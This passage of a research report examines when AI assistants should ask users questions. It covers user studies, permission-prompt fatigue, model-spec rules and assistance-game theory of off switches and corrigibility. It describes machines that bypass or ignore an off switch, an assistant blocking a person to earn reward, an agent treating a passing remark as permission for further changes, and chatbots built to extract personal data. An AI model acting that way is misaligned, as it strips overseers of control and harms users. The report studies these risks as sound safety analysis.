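| Answers that were wrong | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

Mistaken answers sent the program in the wrong direction, so it needed more questions and people were more likely to give up. These people had just read the product description, so someone who only half knows what they want would probably make more mistakes. People answered a small set of questions wrong almost every time, which suggests designers could avoid much of the problem by finding and removing those questions.

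The participants were crowdworkers paid to find a product, so ordinary shoppers might give up sooner. The program also built its questions from a fixed template, and current language models can ask better ones. In the image-description study with 76 people, participants answered fewer questions and still got a closer match when the questions were better.

### Approving without reading

Coding agents interrupt their users far more often than most chatbots do, usually to ask permission to run a command or change a file. Unlike clarifying questions, these prompts only ask the user to approve or reject an action the agent has already chosen. They still show what can happen when software asks people for input dozens of times a day.

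According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. For a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

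The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. But other evidence points the same way. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the real figures may be worse.

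Some users stop reading prompts because the prompts tell them little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that frequent prompts can also lead people to grant more access than they should.

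It is unclear how much of this applies to clarifying questions. Zheng and colleagues asked each participant only six questions, which is too few to show fatigue. People also seem to pay more attention when a request concerns what they want. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of permission prompts, though a plan also contains more to disagree with. But a clarifying question that offers a default answer and an "OK" button might get little more attention than a permission prompt.

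### What questions reveal about the user

Questions can also draw out facts that people would not have volunteered. The answer to "Does anyone have dietary restrictions?" may reveal a guest's illness or religion to a company the guest has never dealt with. Other questions are directly about health, as when the assistant in the Google study asked one person about recent infections, surgeries or injuries.

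People already tell chatbots a great deal about themselves. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found identifying information even where one might not expect it, in 48% of translation conversations and 16% of code-editing ones. Questions can lead people to disclose more. In a randomized trial with 502 people, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots built to seek personal information obtained significantly more of it than an ordinary chatbot. The most effective ones were friendly and supportive, and raised little more concern about privacy than the ordinary one.

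Users may even take intrusive questions as a sign of good service. In an experiment with 84 people, *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that participants often thought a chatbot's probing questions were necessary for good advice, and they rated the probing chatbot as more empathetic and trustworthy. The chatbots in both studies had a hidden purpose, so the results don't show that ordinary clarifying questions do harm, but they suggest that users can't reliably tell from the conversation whether a question serves them or someone else.

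*Data minimization*, a principle in many privacy laws, is a partial answer. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) defines it as collecting only the personal information that a specified purpose requires. An assistant booking a dinner could ask whether the restaurant needs vegetarian options, without asking who needs them or why. This fits the value-of-information rule, because an answer that can't change the booking isn't worth asking for. But a relevant answer can still be too private to ask for, so the assistant has to weigh what the user would reveal by answering as well as the time it would take.

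### What to measure besides satisfaction

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, users' satisfaction rose along with their acceptance of faulty answers, so a designer who tracks only satisfaction could mistake reduced vigilance for success. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies of people making decisions with AI, separates trust, which researchers usually measure by asking people, from over-reliance and under-reliance, which they can measure by what people do. For an assistant that asks questions, this means recording how often users accept correct answers and how often they accept faulty ones. To do this, designers need to plant some faults, both in matters the questions cover and in matters they don't.

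Records of ordinary use can help but are harder to interpret. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests tracking how often people open sources and ask follow-up questions, because little checking combined with heavy reliance may be a warning sign. But people may also ask fewer follow-up questions because the answers already match their preferences, which accounted for some of the drop in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

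The other studies suggest further measures: how many people give up and why, how often their answers are wrong, whether they read less carefully as a session goes on, and how many personal facts they give that never affect the result. Researchers should also test whether the questions themselves change what people want, since a user steered towards an option may still be satisfied with it.

### Remedies

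The largest tested improvement comes from automating routine checks instead of leaving them to the user. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, while the company's automated check blocked 89% of the same set. This works for commands that are harmful in almost any context. The check can't discover a preference the user hasn't stated, but a similar one could compare a lock's installation date with a deadline the user has already given.

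Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked fewer actions that overstepped the agent's task than approving each action or using an automated reviewer did. For most of their rules, people had chosen "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act, when they were likely to click through the prompt.

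Another remedy is to make people think before they accept. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Before their final judgment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

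People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, but the difference was significant only compared with the "what if" group, not with those who just clicked. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was significantly less accurate overall than the group with no prompt, so it is uncertain whether the exercise helps. Users' opinions were again a poor guide to which version worked better, since they found the "what if" version more helpful although it had the highest rate of accepted errors.

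Zheng and colleagues propose remedies specific to clarifying questions but have not tested them. An assistant could show which requirements it has checked and which parts of its answer still rest on assumptions. After answering, it could also ask the user to compare a proposed schedule with their deadline. Most specifically, they suggest that the system check its work hardest on the matters it has asked about, since users are least likely to catch a mistake there. Simply marking those matters as "covered" could make things worse by confirming the user's impression that nothing is left to check.

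## What developers tell their models to do when a request is unclear

A developer that wants its model to ask at the right moments has to describe those moments to the people and programs that train it. Some leading companies publish these descriptions, including OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert et al., 2026) reports that other developers around the world have begun to publish similar documents but have little independent guidance on how to write them.

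OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to do more than obey instructions literally. When OpenAI released the newest version of its Spec on October 29, 2026, it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models also need to understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. These aims don't specify what a model should do when it can't tell what the user intended.

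### How OpenAI's rule grew

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. The 2024 draft, which DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec* reproduces, also had a setting for whether the model was in a live conversation, where it could chat and ask clarifying questions. Otherwise, it was to produce only the requested content.

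By April 2025, OpenAI was treating clarifying questions as a way to prevent harm. It told its models to identify which actions depended on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask where appropriate. In September 2025, after releasing an agent that could act for its users, the company added rules on how far an agent may go on its own and how it should limit side effects, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

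OpenAI's October 2025 version illustrates the danger with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI filed this under "misaligned goals", a category that mixed two problems. If the assistant misread "clean up", it failed at task alignment and could have avoided the mistake by asking whether to delete the files or sort them into folders. Asking that question might not prevent a failure of goal alignment, in which an assistant pursues an aim of its own.

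The 2026 revision drops this category and divides risks into manipulation by third parties, harmful instructions, and failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and would have preferred to keep misaligned goals separate from errors in carrying out a task.

### What the rule requires

Under the October 2025 text, the model should weigh how bad a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of asking, which is the value-of-information comparison without the numbers. It should first look for the missing information in the conversation, the user's files or on the web, and ask only if it is still uncertain. It should usually attempt the task and say what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous.

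OpenAI gives examples of when a model should answer an unclear request and when it should ask a question first. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and offer to look at a different Rochester. If a user wants help with a Valentine's Day card for a husband, the model should ask about tone and shared memories, because a generic card would be little help. If a user asks for the roster of "the Giants", the model should ask which team the user means or cover all of them, unless its memory shows that the user follows the San Francisco Giants.

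The model should also assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, so it should avoid trivial questions. This saves time on most requests but works badly where reasonable people differ, such as over which articles they like to read. Interviews did better than written prompts on such matters.

OpenAI assigns each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a *root* rule in a conversation. A user can override a *user-level* rule, but only explicitly. Even hints from the context can override a *guideline*. The advice on clarifying questions is a guideline, so a developer who asks for "only valid JavaScript code" has in effect told the model not to ask any.

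Rules about side effects had more force. In October 2025, a root rule required the model to keep its actions in proportion to the task and avoid irreversible ones where possible. For example, if a user wants to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of promotional email, the model should offer to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the old messages instead of deleting them. Archived messages are easy to restore if the model guesses wrong, so it has less need to ask about each one.

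The 2026 version makes this a user-level rule, so a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change but cites an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already authorise. A related rule, still at the root level, requires a model to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test or a simulation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. Without this rule, an agent that mistakes a real task for a test could delete real files.

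The new version also covers intent in more detail. Its subsection "consider context carefully" describes how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to work out what the user wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Memories can make some questions unnecessary, but they aren't supposed to override details of the current request.

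OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. Asking is one way to follow this rule, because it leaves the decision with the user.

*Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a different approach, a document in which Anthropic explains its intentions and reasons at length. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Specific rules make a model easier to test. Anyone can check whether it asked a needless question about Rochester, but people may disagree about whether a reading was "too liberal". But a model that has learned the reasons for a rule may cope better with a case that no example covers. No experiment in this report compares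 the two approaches on unclear requests.

### Chat, programs and autonomous work

The October 2025 Spec encourages clarifying questions only in interactive settings, where someone can answer them. If a program will use the output directly, the model should carry out the request despite some ambiguity, because a question could end up in the middle of a code file.

In one example, a developer asks the model to translate a short Python function into JavaScript and return only the code, without specifying where the code will run. The model should write it for Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, and state that assumption in a code comment instead of asking. A developer can still let the model ask questions by giving it a separate tool for sending them to the user.

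The setting also affects how much the model should volunteer. Suppose a developer asks for type annotations on code that has an unrelated bug. If the output goes straight into a program, the model should add the annotations and leave the bug alone. In a chat, it should also tell the user about the bug.

A default is harder to set for autonomous work, because an agent that stops whenever it is unsure is of little use. OpenAI wants the agent to ask most of its questions at the start. The agent and user agree on a *scope of autonomy* that covers what the agent may do, what it may spend, and when it has to pause.

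For a business trip to London, the agent might propose a hotel near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. It would also say that it assumes the user prefers non-stop flights, then ask for corrections once, before booking anything. Asking at this point fits the coding experiments in which agents did better when they asked before starting work. Once the limits are agreed, the agent has to keep to them, even if it thinks exceeding them would serve the user better, and stop when its time runs out.

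According to the text, the scope should not be too narrow, because users may get used to approving everything if an agent keeps asking them to confirm trivial actions. This appears to have happened to Anthropic's testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

A product can also require the user to review an action, however the model was trained. OpenAI's release notes for November 2026 describe ChatGPT Wallet, which lets ChatGPT make purchases for its users. The user reviews the seller, the items and the total before ChatGPT pays. A user who reads the screen can catch a wrong order even if the model was confident in its choice.

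### From a written rule to a trained habit

A written rule changes a model's behaviour only if it affects the examples or scores used in training, or if the model reads the rule while it works. OpenAI intended its first *Model Spec* (2024) as guidance for the researchers and labellers who produce data for RLHF.

A labeller who follows the rule would prefer questions about tone and memories to a finished but generic Valentine's card, and would prefer an answer with a stated assumption for the Rochester request. The reward model learns to predict these preferences, and RLHF trains the language model towards the preferred responses.

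Such guidance can correct a labeller's preference for finished answers, but the labeller still rates each reply on its own. The rule also leaves open how much inconvenience is justified to avoid a given mistake, so two labellers could apply it differently.

Developers can also train a model on the rules themselves. OpenAI uses *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before it replies. Anthropic calls its constitution a crucial part of Claude's training.

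Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow these instructions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI gives several reasons. It usually writes the Spec for behaviour it expects up to three months ahead, so training may not have caught up. Some training accidentally teaches the opposite of a rule. No set of examples covers every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. For example, a model could learn to ask about greeting cards without learning why a question was useful there.

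### What deployed models do

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the scenarios OpenAI uses to test whether its models follow the Model Spec. It reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, though part of this comes from testing older models against more recent rules. The scenarios cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. They can reveal that a model breaks a rule, but they are a poor measure of how often it asks too many or too few questions in ordinary use.

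OpenAI's models are further from following the October 2026 version. OpenAI is still exploring new training methods to help them learn its principles, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), which cites Reuters.

In tests by Dutta and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually answered ambiguous requests at once. That doesn't necessarily break OpenAI's rule, under which a model should often guess rather than ask but should also state any assumption that matters.

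OpenAI has also promoted shorter conversations as an advantage. When it released GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT in March 2026, it promised in the release notes that users would get what they asked for "with less back and forth". The model can show a plan before it finishes, so the user can redirect it while it works. This resembles a stated assumption more than a question, because the work continues if the user does nothing. Showing the plan saves time for users who watch it appear, but it does little to protect other users if the model has misunderstood the request.

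A model can also go wrong by treating a remark as an instruction. Belton describes using a model to add a piece to an online archive. The model did this but also regenerated the whole archive and created a new directory. Belton later mentioned, only as information, that the directory should eventually have a different name, and the model treated this as permission for another round of changes.

One user's account can't show how common the problem is, but it does show a weakness in OpenAI's rule, which requires confirmation for actions that go beyond what a request clearly implies. A model that mistakes a comment for a request will treat the change as clearly implied, so it won't ask "Should I rename it now?" Limits agreed in advance would have been more useful here, because they apply even when the model doesn't detect its own mistake. Belton had expected such limits but realised too late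 that the model wasn't working within them.

### When the question itself may be the wrong one

Most clarifying questions are about what the user wants done. In *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), the research organisation Forethought proposes that models should sometimes also ask whether the user is approaching a decision in the right way.

In one scenario, the user heads an AI company whose safety team recommends a pause because it can't rule out that a new model is deceptive. Two competitors are rumoured to be close behind and unwilling to pause. Forethought wants the assistant to point out options between pausing and continuing, such as a 90-day pause with set criteria. The assistant should also ask what evidence would make the user stop, whether the rumours are true, and whether one person should make this decision alone.

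The proposal includes draft text that a developer could add to its rules. It says that clarifying questions are often important before giving advice, but that a model with enough context should give a recommendation when the user wants one. The model has more reason to challenge the user's approach when the stakes are higher or the approach seems more narrow or flawed. It can consider whether the user would thank it for the challenge, now or in hindsight.

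Another example shows when the assistant should stop challenging the user. An executive must divide computing power among several teams and is about to enter a meeting where each will lobby for more. The assistant asks whether the executive can change the meeting's format. When the executive replies that there is no time for a longer process, the assistant accepts this and recommends an allocation.

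Forethought tried its scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the pause scenario, the models mostly gave detailed strategic analysis and rarely questioned the decision process. In the meeting scenario, they focused on the attached plans instead of asking about the executive's constraints. The evidence is weak because the author spent only a couple of days on the project and judged the answers against a personal view of what they should contain. Forethought calls its conclusions very tentative and didn't test whether users made better decisions with the proposed answers.

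The proposal also gives the assistant more room to steer people. Forethought wants it to raise ethical considerations that the user hasn't mentioned, such as the social value of a pandemic bill that wouldn't help a senator politically. To limit the risk of manipulation, the assistant would have to say that it is raising a separate point and leave the decision to the user, though even an openly stated concern can influence someone.

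### When to obey, ask, assume or stop

The table lists working rules drawn from these documents. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's October 2025 text, and the last row comes from Forethought.

| Situation | What the model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is clear, or a step is necessary to carry it out | Obey, and report what it did | Fix a memory leak when the user has turned on automatic edits |
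| The missing fact is in files, memory or a trusted source | Look it up before asking | Use a stored note about the user's favourite team |
| One reading is likely and a mistake is cheap | Act and state the assumption | List colleges in Rochester, New York |
| A program will use the output directly | Follow the requested format without asking | Put the assumption in a code comment |
| A generic result would be almost useless | Ask | Write a Valentine's card |
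| The action is hard to undo, goes beyond the request, or follows an instruction that looks mistaken or planted | Ask for confirmation, or offer a reversible alternative | Archive old emails instead of deleting them |
| The job no longer fits the agreed limits | Stop until the user approves new ones | The London trip will cost more than $4,000 |
| The user faces an unusually important decision | Ask whether the process suits the stakes, then help | Decide whether to pause AI development |

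More than one row can apply to the same request. An agent may be fairly sure which files a user wants deleted, which favours acting on an assumption. But if it may be unable to restore them after a mistake, it should ask first, because the possible loss matters more than its confidence.

Under these rules, an agent told to "Book dinner for six on Friday" would check earlier bookings for the usual price and hour. Past bookings for two wouldn't show whether any of the six guests is vegetarian, so it would ask about diets before choosing a restaurant. It could then reserve a table with free cancellation and tell the user it had assumed the usual hour. If the only suitable table required a deposit that the user hadn't authorised, the agent would ask before paying.

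## Whether asking guards against a system with wrong goals

A company can require its AI system to ask before deleting files, but a system with goals of its own could break the rule, or ask and then ignore the answer. The argument that asking protects people from such a system comes mainly from a mathematical model called the *assistance game*, in which a machine that is unsure what people want has good reason to ask them and to let them stop it. The argument is weakest in its assumptions about people and in applying conclusions about an ideal machine to a trained language model.

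### A shared goal that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for a person and a robot. A hidden quantity θ describes the person's preferences. The person knows θ, but the robot starts out knowing only how likely each possible value is. At each step, both see the state of the world *s* and choose an action, and both then receive the same reward:

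R(*s*, person's action, robot's action; θ).

The robot therefore scores well only if the person gets what they want. That is different from copying the person's desires. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has reason to teach and the robot to learn, even though neither is rewarded separately for doing so. In one example, they make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

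Suppose a paperclip's value, θ, is 0.52 and the other item is worth 0.48. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each item is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two paperclips. But a robot that sees two paperclips learns only that θ is probably above 0.5, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that the items matter about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 from their own work and gains 3.2 from the robot's, though a robot that could talk might ask what the person values instead.

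RLHF separates learning people's preferences from acting on them. Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that an assistant should do both at once. An assistant that must finish learning before it acts has to choose its questions before it knows which answers its plans will depend on. If it can learn while acting, it can postpone a question and meanwhile take the steps that every possible answer would require. For example, it could reserve a table with free cancellation while the host finds out who eats meat.

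### AssistanceZero

Assistance games are very hard to solve because the machine has to plan for every goal the person might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed by using the fact that the person already knows the goal. Even so, experiments stayed small for years, usually with ten or fewer possible goals.

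*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person sees a blueprint of a house and the assistant doesn't. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one. The assistant's neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to plan. An ordinary reinforcement learning method, which had to learn to predict and to act at the same time, built at most 7% of the house.

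The researchers also trained two assistants by imitation, the method used in the early stages of most language model training. They tested all three assistants with a simulated builder.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates people building | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
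| Trained on the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated the assistance-game version 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the better imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game version than when they built alone. When a player broke a block in a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

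These are good results for task alignment in a setting with a fixed goal and an exact score. The assistant learned by watching and never asked a question in words. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare the assistant with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to the game.

They also describe a hazard that does concern goals. In one variant of the ordinary method, they rewarded the assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself. They warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by preventing the person from building, so that it could place the blocks instead. The assistant's incentive to cooperate depends on sharing a reward with the person, so a small change to the scoring can remove that incentive.

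### Why an uncertain machine would accept an off switch

A machine with a fixed goal has reason to disable its off switch, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how uncertainty about the goal changes this. In the game, a machine considering an action can take it immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait, which in effect asks a person "May I do this?" The person then either allows the action or switches the machine off, which is worth 0.

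Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

A person who always judges correctly allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine does better by waiting, even though it expects the action to be good.

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

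0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

If the person errs 30% of the time, the expected value of deferring to them is 3. At 40% it is 2, the same as for acting without deferring. If the person errs more often than that, a machine whose only goal is to serve the person's interests does better to bypass the switch.

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the machine should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

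| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general result for people who err mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

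σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules its best guess).

The slope is how much the chance of permission rises as the action gets more valuable. It is high when the person's decisions depend on what is actually good for them. If the person pressed the switch at random, the slope would be zero and the machine would have no reason to wait.

Making the machine as unsure as possible doesn't fix this. In the paper's simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra doubt made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Some people are also unsuitable judges. The paper gives the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, who shouldn't be given an off switch.

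A machine can also have reason to ask even when its questions give people little protection. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. If a person allows every good action and about 86% of bad ones, waiting in the example above is worth about 2.5, slightly more than acting, so the machine still asks. But the bad action goes ahead about 35% of the time, compared with 40% if the machine never asks.

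### When obedience does better

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. They measured the advantage of letting it decide as

E[value of the robot's choice − value of the order].

A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person's orders, so it repeats all the person's mistakes. A robot with a correct model of the person provably never does worse on average than the obedient robot, and does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. This second robot infers the person's preferences from the orders so far, then picks the action that best satisfies those preferences. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

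These results no longer hold if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose an assistant's model of restaurant preferences covers price and distance but not diet. When the user orders a table at an expensive vegetarian place across town, the assistant can only interpret the order as a mistake, so it books the steakhouse next door. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more and still did better than the always-obedient robot.

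The researchers also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking how often it would have chosen the same action using its own model and just one order. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. The paper concludes that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to follow an order, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience".

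### When the machine's model is wrong

A machine with a faulty model may ignore even an order to stop. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a programming error. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky action's true value. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the machine calculate +54 where the true value is −50.

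Whatever the person says, the risky action looks better to the faulty machine than the alternative, so the machine takes it. This leads to the loss of 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives. An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it.

Carey then has the programmers hard-code the response to the switch. The person orders the safe action and then a shutdown. A working machine earns 1, and a faulty one stops before doing harm and earns 0, for an average of 0.9. The hard-coded switch depends on only one small part of the program being correct, while the earlier design depends on the machine's whole model of what people value.

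But if the faulty machine can avoid the situation where the switch works, the losses return. Rewarding the machine for shutting down makes working machines shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have received fails whenever avoiding the switch brings even a small benefit.

The assistant's model of how people behave can also be wrong. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), simulated people were still learning which options they liked, and an assistant that assumed they already knew could leave them worse off than having no assistant. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes avoiding such assumptions by having the assistant increase the person's control over outcomes without inferring what the person wants.

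### When the machine has learned enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, the problem of *fully updated deference*, applies even if nobody made a programming error. Uncertainty gives a machine reason to defer only while people know something about its goal that it doesn't. The machine may do better by studying people until it has learned all it can, then acting without permission. In the off-switch example, its confidence would rise from 60% to 99%, and it would no longer gain by waiting for a person who errs even 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

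Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine is unsure only about the colour, so it has reason to ask which colour people prefer but not whether anybody wants the paperclips.

One reply is that a machine that has learned people's preferences correctly can stop deferring without doing much harm. If it is right 99% of the time, a less reliable person who overrules it will usually make things worse. On this view, the danger comes from machines that are confident and wrong, like Carey's. That narrows the objection but leaves a hard problem, because a machine that assigns zero probability to the truth, like the paperclip machine studying colour preferences, won't discover it however long it watches people.

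Another reply is that people's goals change, so the machine never finishes learning. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which the person's preferences can differ in every round. It gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee. Over many rounds, the person and machine together earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible when averaged per round.

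They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share, unless a widely held assumption in the theory of computation is false. The guarantee requires the assistant to see the true reward after every round, but a real assistant can't directly observe how well it has served someone. It also requires that the preferences don't react to what the assistant does, so it doesn't cover an assistant that influences what its user wants.

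### A robot that reads actions as signals

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, address a different way people can lose control. A "corrigible" machine is one that people can correct. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and two blocks already stand in a stack. The two remaining blocks can either both go at the side, or one can go at the side and one on top. The person wants both at the side, but the robot gives that shape a probability of only 20%.

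The person places a block at the side. A robot that treats this as ordinary work towards a goal learns little, since either shape needs a side block. If *b* is its starting probability for the shape the person wants, the new probability is at most

2*b* / (1 + *b*),

which here is 33%. The robot therefore puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had placed a block on top, the robot would have put one at the side, with the same result. Whenever *b* is below one third, the person has no move that produces the right shape, however rationally they act.

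The proposed robot instead infers the goal by considering what a person would do if they knew a robot was watching. Someone who wanted a block on top would place it there, because even the simpler robot would then complete the shape correctly. A block placed on the side therefore signals the other shape. If people choose perfectly, this robot becomes certain of the right goal after one move, whatever it believed before.

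This partly answers Yudkowsky, since it shows that a machine can be nearly sure of the wrong goal and still respond to a person. But the proof covers only games in which each goal has its own signal and the person gives up nothing by sending it. The person has to choose actions with the signal in mind, and if people sometimes choose badly, a machine that starts out very confident may keep the wrong goal. The right goal must also be one the machine already considers possible. In this game a spoken question would solve the problem more simply, but a machine too confident to ask could still benefit from reading actions this way.

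### The case for following instructions

Carey's hard-coded switch works because the machine obeys one command without judging it. Some people argue that developers should go further and train systems to follow instructions rather than work out what people value. In Seth Herd's version, which he calls "do what I mean and check", the system tries to carry out what the person meant by an instruction, not just its literal wording, and checks with them before taking important steps.

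The main attraction is that the system only has to understand the present instruction, not everything people care about. "Stop" is also an instruction, so the person can correct the system without first changing its estimate of human values. Yudkowsky's objection also has less force here, because a system that aims to follow the next instruction still needs to hear it, however much it knows about the person, unless it starts acting on predictions of what the person will say. Milli and colleagues' advice to favour obedience while models of people are unreliable gives this position some support.

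The system can misread a command. Checking with the user reduces that risk, but the user may approve the check without reading it, or may share the misunderstanding that made the command wrong.

Misuse is harder to prevent. A system that reliably does what its user intends will also do so when the user intends harm, and checking with that user will only confirm the order. Milli and colleagues give the milder example of a child who switches a self-driving car to manual control by accident. The car should refuse, which requires judgment about more than the instruction.

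Developers also have to decide whose instructions count, and a version of this problem arises in assistance games with several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that watches several people act and then tries to serve them all. When their goals conflict, people can gain by exaggerating what they want.

The researchers show that if people care mostly about what the robot does afterwards, a predictable rule can prevent such manipulation only by limiting the robot to two possible outcomes or letting one person decide. People have less incentive to mislead the robot when doing so has a downside for them, such as having to live with the results of their own misleading actions. They would face no such downside if the robot simply asked each of them.

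Both approaches favour asking when the request is unclear and the stakes are high. They differ most when someone gives a clear order that the person will probably regret. An ideal machine in an assistance game disobeys if it is confident enough that the order is a mistake. A system built on Herd's proposal would raise the problem and comply if the person insisted. The assistance machine does better than Herd's system only if its model of the person is right, so the choice depends on how far designers trust that model.

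Neither approach removes the problem of goal alignment. Following instructions is also a goal that training has to produce, and a system could learn to follow them only because doing so earns a high score.
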